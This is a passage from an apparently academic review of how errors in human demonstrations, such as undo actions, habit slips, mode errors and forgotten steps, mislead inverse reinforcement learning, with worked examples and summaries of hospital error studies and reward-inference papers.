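Reversals revealed none of the problems that people had in forming a strategy, but there were only three of these, too few to prove much. Reversals also revealed few of the problems people had in finding a feature. Akers and colleagues point out that people who don't know how to proceed tend to browse the menus or stop working, which leaves nothing to undo.

### Reasons for reversing an action

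According to Akers's dissertation, people use undo and similar commands to recover from slips and mistakes, explore what a command does, compare designs, remove temporary work, switch back and forth to see what an action changed, and reverse things the software did by itself, such as an unwanted spelling correction. The hospital interviews add another reason, a change of mind after new information. Each reason should leave somewhat different signs in a recording, although the signs below are mostly predictions based on examples.

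| Reason | Delay and steps reversed | What comes next | Was the reversed action intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip caught at once | Short, usually one step | Nearly the same action with one detail changed | No |
| Mistake found from its result | After a result appears, sometimes several steps | Another method or value for the same purpose | Yes |
| Exploring a command | Short, often repeated with other commands | A different command, or a return to earlier work | Yes, as a trial |
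| Comparing alternatives | After a look at each version, often with undo and redo in turn | Another version, or the first one again | Yes, as a candidate |
| Change of mind | Any delay, often after new information | An action that suits the new decision, or none | Yes |
| Removing temporary work | After the step it helped with | More work, with no replacement | Yes |

The demonstrator's next action is probably the most useful of these signs. If the clerk removes a scan from one invoice and attaches it to the next, she almost certainly attached it to the wrong invoice at first. If she replaces it with a sharper scan of the same page, the first was an acceptable attempt that she improved. The number of steps undone is less reliable, because someone who notices a slip late may have to undo several good steps to reach it.

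No single sign is enough to show why someone undid an action. A clerk who changes "Facilities" to "Contract services" within two seconds may have clicked the wrong item, or she may have seen a colleague's note about the January change. The speed and type of correction are the same in both cases, but a recording that shows the note opening would help to tell them apart.

The task also affects why people are likely to press undo. Akers suggests that they compare designs only when they are free to decide what to make, and that they explore commands and reverse mistakes mostly when nobody has told them how to do the task. Slips can happen in any task. He had not tested this theory, but if it is right, a clerk who fills in the same form all day will have fewer reasons to press undo than someone designing a poster.

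### Precision and recall

Two different proportions describe how well undo works as a detector of errors. Precision is the share of flagged actions that really were errors, and recall is the share of all errors that the detector flags:

precision = flagged errors / all flagged actions

recall = flagged errors / (flagged errors + missed errors).

The hospital interviews measure precision but can't measure recall, because nobody phones a clinician about an order that the computer did not flag. The missed errors include wrong orders that the clinician cancelled too late for the rule to catch, those that the clinician cancelled but never replaced, those that a pharmacist or nurse stopped, and those that nobody noticed.

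Interviews can estimate what share of the flagged wrong-frequency orders were errors, but not what share of all wrong-frequency errors the rule caught. The rule flagged 13,186 of about 6.2 million orders. If 86% of the flagged orders were errors, clinicians had corrected about 11,350 wrong frequencies, or 0.18% of all orders. If 0.2% of orders have the wrong frequency when clinicians first place them, the rule's recall is about 92%, but if 2% do, its recall is only 9%.

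The earlier calculation about the invoice in the Archive folder needed the chance that the clerk undoes an intended action and the chance that she undoes a slip. Checks of flagged events can roughly estimate how often people undo intended actions, if researchers also know the total number of actions. In the wrong-frequency data, the rate is about 3 in 10,000 under that narrow rule. The checks don't show how often people undo slips, so a learner can't use them to decide what it means when the clerk leaves something alone.

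Precision does not transfer well from one setting to another either, because it depends on how common errors are. In the Archive example, the clerk undid 60% of her slips and 5% of her intended actions. At those rates, precision is 71% if 17% of her filings there are slips, but 11% if 1% are. In Akers's first pilot study, people undid more than half of their uses of a SketchUp command that pulls a flat shape into a solid one, so the undo rate for that command would not reliably predict the rate for a web form.

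A single figure for recall can also hide differences between kinds of error. Typists under time pressure tried to correct about a third of their errors, while the nurses in the 1962 hospital study noticed none of theirs. A detector based on reversals would have had a recall of zero for those nurses. It would also miss the clerk's 15 cleaning bills if she has not heard about January. A program trained to recognise errors from undone actions would learn what noticed errors look like, and might treat the cleaning bills as examples of correct work.

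To estimate recall, someone would have to check a random sample of the actions the clerk never reversed, comparing the amounts with the paper invoices and the categories with the current rules. This check would find only departures from the company's standard, so someone would still have to ask the clerk what she had meant.

### Trials that count only corrected errors

Several hospital studies have used retract-and-reorder to test ways of preventing errors, and the measure's unknown recall affects them too. The 2013 study used it to estimate that clinicians placed 5,246 wrong-patient orders in four hospitals during 2009. A trial then followed 4,028 clinicians and about 3.3 million orders. One group had to confirm the patient's identity before ordering, and another had to re-enter it. A third group worked as usual, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*. ECRI's *Two Interventions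 to Reduce Wrong-Patient CPOE Orders* (2012) reports that both changes substantially reduced the errors.

Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records*, tested the common safety recommendation that clinicians open only one patient's record at a time. Of the 3,356 clinicians in the trial, some were limited to one open record and the rest could open up to four. The restriction did not reduce wrong-patient orders. However, clinicians who could open four records usually had only one open when they placed an order, so the trial was a weak test of whether extra open records cause errors.

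Patient photographs look more promising. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found that the odds of a flagged event in a children's hospital system were 40% lower when the record included a photograph. They did not assign photographs at random, so other differences between patients could explain some of the gap.

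All these comparisons count only errors that clinicians made and then corrected. If clinicians start noticing more or fewer of their errors, the count will change even if they make as many as before. Suppose they make 1,000 wrong-patient orders and correct 600 of them within the time limits. If a new alert makes them overconfident, so that they correct only 400, the measured number of errors falls by a third while 200 more go uncorrected. Random assignment would not prevent this, because the alert itself causes the drop in corrections.

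Spector and colleagues argue that corrected errors are worth counting because they arise in the same way as errors that harm patients and are far more common. Garrod and colleagues accept that the causes are shared but warn against treating the two kinds of error as the same. The warning seems right, since errors with the same cause can still differ in how easy they are to notice. A trial could allow for this by checking a random sample of the orders that nobody cancelled.

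## Why habit, mode and omission errors defeat random-noise models

Recordings don't mark errors that nobody reversed, and a learner cannot ask the demonstrator about every action. Most methods for inferring goals therefore assume that people usually pick the better action and otherwise err at random. This assumption works well enough for typing errors, but it can fail badly when errors follow a pattern, as they do when people act from habit, misjudge the state of a system or forget a step.

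### Two models of random error

The usual form of this allowance is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(*a* | *s*) = exp(β × *Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β × *Q*(*s*, *a*′)).

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and the sum covers every available action *a*′. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly these values affect the choice. The demonstrator chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the best action when β is large. If the clerk has two options and β is 1, she will take the better one 95% of the time when it is worth 3 points more than the other, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1 point more.

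A simpler model uses a fixed error rate, ε. The demonstrator takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the others at random. Under this model a serious error is as likely as a trivial one, whereas the Boltzmann model makes serious errors rarer. For a single choice between two options, the models are interchangeable. For example, a Boltzmann model gives an error rate of 10% when β times the difference in value is about 2.2.

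Both models assume that the best action is the most likely one. They also assume that errors are independent, so once the learner knows the goal and the current situation, earlier errors don't help it predict the next one.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) shows mathematically why the Boltzmann model's prediction of a person's next action does not depend on their past actions. The model can assign a probability to a whole sequence of actions. To predict the next action, the learner divides the probability of the sequence including that action by the probability of the sequence so far. The terms for past actions cancel, leaving a probability that depends only on the current situation. In the paper's example, a person can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days running, although route B is the shortest. If the learner knows that the person just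 wants to get to work, the model still predicts route B on the fifth day, as confidently as on the first.

The problem is worse for a learner that has to infer the goal. Its model of the person's errors is fixed, so repeated observations can only change its estimate of the goal. After enough mornings, it will infer that the walker likes something about route A.

### Habits under time pressure

A capture error can recur wherever a habit overlaps the task, which violates the assumption that errors are independent. If people follow the habit more often than their intention, it also violates the assumption that the intended action is more likely than the error. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, trained habits in the laboratory to find out when they override intentions.

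Twenty-two people learned to press one of four keys for each of four Phoenician letters, and practised for 4,000 trials over four days. The researchers then swapped the keys for two of the letters. Working at their own pace, people took an average of 44 trials to master the new arrangement, compared with 40 when they had barely practised the old one. The difference was not statistically significant, so four days of practice seemed to have left no habit.

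The habit showed up when people had to hurry. They heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The letter appeared at a random moment up to 1.2 seconds before the fourth tone. With about 0.3 to 0.6 seconds to prepare, people often pressed the old key for a letter whose key had been swapped. In the first 0.3 seconds when an accurate response was possible, these errors were 25 percentage points more common after four days of practice than after minimal practice (95% confidence interval 20 to 30). In the next 0.3 seconds, the difference was 7 points.

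Hardwick and colleagues explain this as a race. Seeing the letter prepares the habitual response first, and the correct response replaces it a little later. Whichever is ready when the person moves is the one the experimenter sees. Leaving out guesses and lapses of attention,

P(old key at time *t*) = *F*<sub>old</sub>(*t*) × (1 − *F*<sub>new</sub>(*t*)),

where *F*<sub>old</sub>(*t*) and *F*<sub>new</sub>(*t*) are the probabilities that the habitual and the correct response are ready by time *t*. This model described 17 of the 22 people better than a model without habits after four days of practice, but only one of them after minimal practice.

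A random-noise model predicts that errors would be spread evenly across the three wrong keys, because all three were equally bad, but people favoured the old key. The model also predicts that people would never be more likely to press a wrong key than the correct one. But as preparation time increased, presses of the old key rose above the 25% expected from guessing before correct presses did, so over a short range of preparation times people were more likely to press the old key than the correct one.

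In a second experiment, 14 people practised for 20,000 trials over 20 days. Under time pressure their habitual errors were another 10 points more common. They also made more of these errors without time pressure, and made them quickly. Hardwick and colleagues suggest that they kept up the fast pace that had worked during practice, which left less time for the correct response to replace the habit.

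Someone who has filed cleaning bills under "Facilities" for years is more like these 14 people than the first group. Habit is a more plausible explanation if she clicks that category unusually soon after the menu opens than if she studies the list first. But a clerk who has never heard about the January change could click just as fast.

Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) reanalysed data on action slips and found that habitual responses become active regardless of a person's goals, although people can also use them to pursue a goal. A habitual action is therefore weak evidence of what someone wants today, and better evidence of what they wanted while the habit was forming.

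### Errors that last as long as a false belief

Mode errors recur for a different reason. Suppose the clerk's form has a switch between invoices and credit notes, and a colleague has left it on credit notes. Every invoice the clerk enters will be wrong in the same way until she notices the switch. These wrong entries in the recording all come from one mistaken belief about how the form is set.

In *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992) studied mode errors using a simplified version of vi, a text editor in which the same keys either type letters or move the cursor, depending on the mode. Twelve experienced vi users and twelve people new to it had to insert the string "errorerror" after every capitalised word in a document. Another computer beeped every few seconds, and they had to turn to it to click on a number, which made it easy to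 forget which mode the editor was in.

Each person worked under four conditions. They switched modes either with keys or by holding down a foot pedal while they typed text, and the screen either turned dark pink during text entry or stayed white. The pedal and the pink screen each reduced mode errors. The pedal accounted for 15.6% of the variation in the number of errors, and the screen colour for 4.8%. People also resumed editing faster after an interruption with the pedal, but the pink screen had no significant effect on this. In a second experiment, a pedal that people had to keep pressed gave them a better sense of the mode than one that locked in place.

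So the same people, with the same goal, made more or fewer errors depending on what the equipment showed about its state. A learner that estimates β from someone's work in one program cannot safely assume the same value for another, because β depends partly on the program.

The errors also came in runs. In one example from Sellen and colleagues, a person types "errorerror" and then, without first leaving text entry, types "llk", which are cursor commands. Each of those keys would have been right if the person had already switched modes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone misjudges the mode on 2% of occasions and then types three keys before noticing. The run has a probability of about 0.02. A learner that treats the keys as three independent errors at 2% each calculates a probability of 0.000008, which is 2,500 times smaller, so it will be much too likely to infer that the person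 meant to type those letters.

Sellen and colleagues used timing to separate mode errors from errors of hand-foot coordination, which looked almost identical. People using the pedal sometimes pressed a letter just before their foot came down or up. If the gap was less than 200 ms, the researchers classed the error as one of coordination, since the person evidently knew about the change of mode.

Sellen and colleagues also could not tell why experienced users often pressed Escape when they were already out of text entry. The extra press does no harm in vi, and many experts make it as a precaution, but it could also mean that the person had lost track of the mode. The researchers ran the analysis with and without these presses and reached the same main conclusions. A program that learned from such recordings could safely keep the extra Escape in vi, but in a web form the same key might close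 a window and lose the clerk's entry.

Experts made more mode errors than novices on average, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. A learner that assumes a higher β for experienced demonstrators would therefore be wrong about this kind of error.

### Steps left over after the main goal

Forgotten steps are also spread unevenly through a task. Byrne and Bovair (1997), in *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, studied the postcompletion error, in which people forget a step that remains after they have achieved their main goal. Their typical example is someone who takes the cash from a machine and leaves the bank card in it. The person knows that the card has to come out, so this is a lapse.

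How often people make this error depends on what else they have to remember. *Human Error as an Emergent Property of Action Selection and Task Place-Holding*, which describes a later computer simulation, puts the combined effect of memory capacity and memory load in Byrne and Bovair's experiment at 45%. It also reports that interruptions had a 30% effect on the same error in a stock-trading task, but only a 3% effect on omissions in another task. The tasks differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that the step after the goal is unusually easy to forget.

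A Boltzmann learner can explain why one step is forgotten more often than others only by giving that step a lower value. Suppose that after submitting each invoice a clerk should move the supplier's email to a folder called "Done". She forgets this 10% of the time, and each of the earlier steps 1% of the time. If the learner uses the same β for every step, β times the value of the step must be 4.6 for each earlier step (the logarithm of 99, the odds that she does it) and 2.2 for moving the email (the logarithm of 9). The learner will infer that she cares less than half as much about moving the email as about each earlier step. A program that maximised the resulting reward might leave the email where it was whenever time was short.

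A learner that modeled postcompletion errors would predict more omissions after the main goal is achieved, and more still after an interruption. It could then attribute the same 10% to forgetting. But it would have to identify the step that achieved the main goal, which a list of clicks does not mark. The clerk's missing scans fit this explanation less well, because she attaches a scan before she submits the form. She may feel, though, that an invoice is finished once the fields are full.

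### The driver who wanted fish

Norman's trip to the fish shop shows how badly the assumptions can distort an inference about someone's goal. He does not report how often he arrived home without fish, so suppose that a driver sets out for the shop ten times and turns towards home on six of those trips. The learner observes only which way he turns. It has two candidate goals, shop and home, and assumes a random error rate of 10%.

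If he wanted to go home, he chose correctly six times and erred four times, and the probability of any particular order of trips is 0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴. If he wanted to go to the shop, he erred six times and chose correctly four times, and the probability is 0.1⁶ × 0.9⁴. The ratio is 9², so the record favours home over the shop by 81 to 1.

More data makes this worse. If he turns for home on 60 of 100 trips, the ratio becomes 9²⁰, or about 12 billion billion to 1. A strong prior that the driver was going to the shop, perhaps because he had said so, might outweigh the evidence from ten trips, but hardly the evidence from a hundred.

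Now suppose the learner knows that habit takes this driver home 60% of the time when he is heading for the shop. The probability of the ten trips if he wants the shop is then 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 0.0012. If he wants to go home, it is still 0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴, or about 0.00005. The record now favours the shop by about 22 to 1. The four turns towards the shop outweigh the six towards home because habit explains only the turns home.

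Even this calculation probably overstates the support for "wants home". If a driver wants to go home, his intention and his habit both favour the road home, so he should take the road to the shop much less than 10% of the time. If he took it only 1% of the time, the ratio in favour of the shop would be about 127,000 to 1.

The learner can also go wrong within a single trip. After missing the turning, the driver may pass three more junctions where he could double back, all out of the same habit. A learner that counts each junction as an independent choice gets 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1 in favour of home, from one error. Norman quotes a similar case from William James: very absent-minded people go to their bedrooms to dress for dinner, take off one garment after another and end up in bed.

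### Fitting the error rate

The learner could estimate the error rate from the recording, along with the goal, instead of assuming 10%. *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2015), for example, includes the demonstrator's suboptimality in its model.

This does make the learner less overconfident about the driver. If he wants to go home, the best-fitting error rate is 40%. If he wants to go to the shop, it would be 60%, but the model doesn't allow rates above 50%, because he would then be taking the worse road more often than the better one. With the shop's rate limited to 50%, the ten trips favour home by only 1.2 to 1.

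| What the learner assumes about errors | After 6 of 10 turns for home | After 60 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at a fixed 10% | 81 to 1 for home | About 12 billion billion to 1 for home |
| Random, at the best-fitting rate up to 50% | 1.2 to 1 for home | 7.5 to 1 for home |
| Habit causes 60% of trips to the shop to end at home | 22 to 1 for the shop | About 30 trillion to 1 for the shop |

Even with a fitted error rate, the learner infers the wrong goal, and enough trips would push the probability it assigns to that goal close to 1. Allowing error rates above 50% does not help, because "wants the shop and errs 60% of the time" then fits the trips exactly as well as "wants home and errs 40% of the time". This is a small version of the perverse planner that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

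In practice a learner would also fit the error rate to the whole recording, which restores much of the overconfidence. Suppose that during the ten trips the driver passes 90 other junctions and takes a wrong turn at two of them. The fitted error rate drops to 6% assuming he wants to go home and 8% assuming he wants the shop. The record then favours home by about 180 to 1, more than with the original guess of 10%.

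If he turns for home on only four of the ten trips, the learner infers the right goal. But it counts six errors at 100 junctions and fits an error rate of 6%, although his rate at the other 90 is only about 2%. This overestimate makes it learn more slowly from everything else he does. One ordinary turn would favour the road he took by 44 to 1 at the true rate, but by only about 16 to 1 at the fitted rate. If he sometimes makes a deliberate detour to a pharmacy, the learner is also more likely to treat it as an error.

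*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant β with one that varies between situations. The model can then be noisy at the turning for the fish shop and precise elsewhere, which corrects the overestimate. But it still fails to recover the goal when the person takes the habitual road more than half the time, because as long as β cannot go below zero, the better road is never less likely than the worse one.

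With two options, people have to choose the wrong one more than half the time for errors to outnumber correct choices. With more options, a wrong one can be chosen less than half the time and still be chosen more often than the right one. The experiments by Hardwick and colleagues suggest that capture errors usually stay in the minority if people have time to think, so the driver's 60% is probably unusual outside rushed or distracted work. A false belief, however, can make someone wrong every time. A clerk who has not noticed the switch on her form gets every invoice wrong, and all 15 of the cleaning bills are in the old category. No random error rate will explain those as attempts to file correctly.

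### Giving less weight to unreliable actions

Researchers had begun to move beyond a single noise rate well before Lerner. Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, assume that most demonstrations are reliable and a few are very wrong. They give every action its own reliability, α, which replaces β in the Boltzmann formula. The learner counts an action fully as evidence of the reward when α is near 1 and ignores it when α is near 0.

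The learner must estimate these values along with the reward. Zheng and colleagues write α as exp(−γ²) and give γ a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The peak pulls most actions towards full reliability, while the tails let a few have almost none without much penalty. The algorithm estimates each action's reliability from its current estimate of the reward, then re-estimates the reward using those reliabilities as weights. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

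The first test used simulated travellers who cross a grid at the lowest cost. In 10% of the journeys the traveller's reliability averaged 0.1, and in the rest it averaged 0.9. The method recovered the rewards and identified the unreliable journeys more accurately than one that treated every journey as equally reliable. It also did better than a version that used a normal distribution instead of the Laplace, whose shorter tails made it harder to disregard a bad journey completely.

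A second test used more than 3,000 taxi journeys on about 500 stretches of road in Shenzhen to learn how undesirable each stretch is to a driver trying to reach a destination efficiently. In the training data, 10% of the journeys were by empty taxis looking for passengers or by drivers plainly taking a detour. The method predicted new journeys with passengers better than the two alternatives did.

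This approach suits the clerk's lapses. If 4 of her 200 invoices have no scan, the learner can set those 4 aside and still place a high value on attaching one. The approach works much less well for the fish shop trips. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that methods of this kind need a majority of expert demonstrations to identify the anomalous ones. If six trips out of ten end at home, the learner will probably treat the four successful trips as the anomalies. It also can't find an anomaly among the 15 cleaning bills, because they are identical.

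The simulated test was also easy, since the unreliable travellers chose almost at random and shared no habit or false belief. The taxis were harder because the empty ones had a consistent goal of their own. Zheng and colleagues also mention bad journeys caused by inexperienced drivers who have wrong ideas about the roads, which are mistakes, and by dishonest drivers who take detours to increase the fare, which are violations. These lead to different conclusions about what the driver wants, but the method gives both a low α and extracts no further information from either.

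Brown and colleagues avoid the need for a majority by also having someone rank the demonstrations from worst to best. The learner then looks for a reward function that gives higher totals to the higher-ranked ones. In tests on video games and simulated robots, the resulting policies often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. Ranking the driver's four successful trips above the other six would point the learner towards the shop, even though the successful trips are outnumbered. For the robot tests, however, Brown and colleagues took the demonstrations from a program at different stages of its training and ranked them by their true scores. The clerk would have to rank her own work, and she would see nothing wrong with a bill under "Facilities" if she had not heard about January.

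### Treating repeated errors as one choice

The Boltzmann policy distribution, which Laidlaw and Dragan introduced in 2022, deals with independence directly. Instead of applying the Boltzmann formula to each choice or to a sequence of choices, they apply it to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × *J*(π)).

*J*(π) is the expected total reward from following policy π. In effect, the person picks one policy and sticks to it. They are more likely to pick a good policy than a bad one, but someone who picks a slightly bad one will keep making the same errors, and the learner can discover those errors by watching.

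In the walk-to-work example, the learner starts with a spread of possible policies. If it ignores the lengths of the routes and uses the same starting assumptions as Laidlaw and Dragan's main experiments, it gives route A a probability of one third on the first day. After seeing the person take that route once, it predicts a repeat with probability 0.75, and after four days with probability 0.91. Knowing that B is shorter would lower these probabilities somewhat.

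Laidlaw and Dragan tested the idea on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Each model predicted a player's next action from what the player had done so far in a game lasting less than three minutes. The ordinary Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The new model did nearly as well as one trained by imitation on a separate set of human games, although it had used no human data before the game began. In their illustrated examples, a player returns to the same position several times and repeats the same poor move, and the new model learns to predict it.

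They also used both models to train a computer partner for the game. Partners trained with the policy distribution did consistently better than those trained with the Boltzmann model, though the tests used a simulated human player. Surprisingly, partners that could remember the player's earlier actions did about as well as those that could not. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that partners with memory are hard to train. Alternatively, experience with a wider variety of players may have helped more than adapting to a particular one.

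The model had the true reward in all these tests. They show that it can predict what a person with a known goal will get wrong, which is easier than working out the goal. Laidlaw and Dragan expect the model to improve reward inference too, but left that to later work.

As a rough calculation, suppose the driver chooses a policy once and follows it on every trip. If he wants to go home, he is nine times as likely to choose always taking the road home as always taking the road to the shop, and the reverse holds if he wants the shop. A policy of turning for home 60% of the time then favours "wants home" by 9 to the power of 0.2, or about 1.6 to 1. More trips make the learner surer of the 60% but barely change that ratio, so the absurd confidence after 100 trips disappears.

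The model still rates home as the more likely goal, because it assumes that people are close to optimal, and a driver who misses the shop on most of his trips is not. Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge that the model may do poorly with very suboptimal people. To conclude that he wants fish, the learner has to know which of the two roads he habitually takes. It could learn this from recordings of his ordinary drives home, when his destination is known.

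## Tests of learners that allow for false beliefs and faulty plans

A learner can infer false beliefs the same way it infers habits, from recordings of tasks with known goals. When someone does something that won't achieve the goal, the learner can search for a belief that would make the action sensible. Since about 2015, researchers have tested learners that explain odd actions by a false belief or by a plan that stops too early. Most of the people in these tests were simulated.

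### False beliefs about the controls

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied users who misunderstand how a system responds to them. Their learner assumes that a user chooses nearly the best action for a world that works as the user believes it does. The value of an action is then

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × (*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ*V*(*s*′)).

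*T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability the user assigns to action *a* in situation *s* leading to situation *s*′. *R* is the reward for that step, *V*(*s*′) is the value of continuing from *s*′, and γ discounts later rewards. The user picks actions according to the Boltzmann formula.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that *T* is how the system really works and searches for *R*. Reddy and colleagues' learner starts with tasks in which it knows *R*, and adjusts *T* to make the user's actions as probable as possible. It then uses that *T* to infer what the user wants in new tasks. The learner needs several known tasks with different targets, because with only one it could explain any behaviour by supposing that the user thinks every action leads straight to the target.

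The first simulated users moved around a grid of 49 squares with false beliefs about the controls, so that one might press "left" and go down. With 1,000 attempts at each training task, the learner recovered these beliefs accurately, especially when they were the same across the whole grid. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learner, which assumed that users knew the controls, failed to find their rewards, but one that used the recovered beliefs succeeded. Estimating the rewards and beliefs together worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

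Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game where the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each played 45 rounds with help from the computer and 45 without. The learner searched 100 combinations of physics settings for those that made the unassisted play look most sensible, and found that people played as though the game ran more slowly than it did. The computer then helped by working out where a player's key press would have taken the lander in the slower game and choosing the real action that came closest to that result. With this help, people landed successfully far more often and crashed far less often (*p* < 0.0001 for both).

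The players also rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7. With help, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not statistically significant. The players seem to have distinguished between the buttons they pressed and the actions they intended.

It is less certain whether the players had a false belief. The help reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which might have improved the landings whatever the players believed, since someone who understands the physics perfectly but reacts slowly would also play better in a slower game. Reddy and colleagues also accept that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the full one is too hard to think through. The researchers tested reward inference only in simulation, not in the human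 study.

The clerk's known tasks could be practice invoices that she is told to file by the current rules. If she puts the cleaning bills under "Facilities", the learner can infer that she thinks this is the right category. The method assumes that a belief stays the same throughout, so it would suit an outdated rule better than her guess about "taxable amount". Its physics models also had at most seven adjustable numbers, and running an accounts department involves far more beliefs than that.

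*What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) addresses a related problem, in which a person with false beliefs about a robot gives it feedback that misrepresents what they want.

### Preferences, beliefs and temptation together

Practice tasks are not always available. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had already tried to infer preferences and beliefs together from ordinary choices. Their method models a range of possible people who differ in their preferences, their beliefs, how randomly they act and how steeply they discount the future, then uses Bayes' rule to infer which of them would probably have made the observed choices.

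In the model, a reward of *u* after a delay of *d* is worth *u* / (1 + *kd*), where *k* is the discount rate. If *k* is 1 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth 55 today, so the person prefers $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes their mind on day 30. Only some of the simulated people foresee this change of mind.

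The test cases are walks through a small town. In one, a diner takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and stops there. The learner infers either that the diner acts very randomly or that they failed to foresee the temptation. If they failed to foresee it, they must value the café more than the doughnuts, because they set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the shop. In another walk, a diner takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. They may be guarding against temptation or, if a noodle shop in the town is closed, they may have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

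A third diner chooses doughnuts twice and the café once. A learner without this account of temptation infers a preference for doughnuts. The full learner gives a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the café, and a higher one if its prior gives less weight to very random behaviour. A probability of 0.59 is barely better than even, which seems about right for three meals. The learner also assumes that the diner's real preference is what they would choose from a distance, which the walks alone can't justify.

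To find out whether these inferences were reasonable, Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to rate explanations of the first two walks. Participants gave their highest ratings to giving in to temptation for the direct route and to avoiding temptation for the long one. However, they had already seen the diner go to the café twice, and they knew that the diner was accurately informed about the restaurants. The experiment therefore shows that people find temptation a natural explanation once they know the diner's preference, which is easier than inferring the preference and the temptation together.

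### Plans that stop too early

The agent that Alanqary and colleagues modelled can go wrong even when all its beliefs are true, because it plans only a limited and randomly varying distance ahead.

The researchers compared the model's guesses about the agent's goal with people's guesses in two tasks. In a maze, the agent wants one of three gems, some behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In the other task, it stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. The researchers designed 16 sequences of moves for each task, some flawless and the rest containing a particular kind of error, and paused them so that participants could choose the most likely goals. After exclusions, 18 people judged the maze task and 27 judged the blocks task.

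The full model's estimates correlated closely with people's average estimates, at 0.87 for the maze and 0.86 for the blocks. In one maze, the agent opens the first of two doors in front of the red gem without collecting the other keys it needs, and gets stuck at the second. As soon as it opened the first door, both people and the full model inferred that its goal was the red gem. The Boltzmann model shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could reach without a key. In the blocks task, when the agent spelled "paer", people and the full model inferred "pear", but the Boltzmann model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from there.

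Different components mattered for different errors. In the maze, models that left out limited planning did badly on faulty plans, and the model that left out action errors did badly when the agent took false steps. In the block task, removing action errors from the model lowered performance the most overall, and removing confused goals lowered it when the agent misspelled a word. The Boltzmann model did surprisingly well on faulty plans in the block task, probably because the agent had to undo only a move or two, which looks like random noise. On sequences that contained only action errors, simpler models did slightly better than the full one.

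People were much better at inferring the goal than at diagnosing the error. When asked about the last two sequences they had seen, they noticed 81% of the errors in the maze and 70% of the errors with the blocks, but they correctly identified action errors only 20% of the time. A learner that needs only the goal may therefore manage without a diagnosis, but a program recorder needs one to determine which step to remove.

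The model also gives every action the same chance of going wrong, whereas people are better at some actions than others. The shopping robot that Lee and colleagues built counts the person's successes and failures at each action. If it starts each count at one, then sees someone succeed once and fail three times at picking up a bottle, it estimates the chance of success as 2 in 6. In simulation, this approach beat a standard planner that had no model of capability, and in a study with 28 people it also earned higher rewards.

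More recently, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) applied limited planning to recordings of real people in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. In one simulated task, 52 people crossed a road on foot, and in another, 47 people overtook cars on a highway. The learner trains several policies on one shared reward function. Each policy adds up the rewards over a fixed number of steps ahead, such as 2 or 10 for the pedestrians, and uses a rough estimate of later rewards. Another part of the system then finds the mixture of these policies that best fits what people did in each situation.

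The table shows how often each method's most probable action matched what the person did in episodes held out of training.

| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method with unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

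Allowing for people's limited foresight clearly helps a reward-learning method predict what they do, though direct imitation still predicts it better. It had less effect on the method's estimates of what people wanted. The rewards inferred by the standard method and the new one had an average correlation of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, and two runs of the same method differed almost as much. The comparison also can't show which set of rewards was closer to people's real preferences.

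### How accurate the model has to be

All these learners use a model of the person that is wrong in some respects. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much such errors harm the learner's inference of the person's reward.

They first prove a discouraging result for tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to fire a thruster. The inferred reward can be badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible value, even when the gap between the model and the person is arbitrarily small in every situation. They measure this gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the actual probability of the person's actions and the probability the model assigns them.

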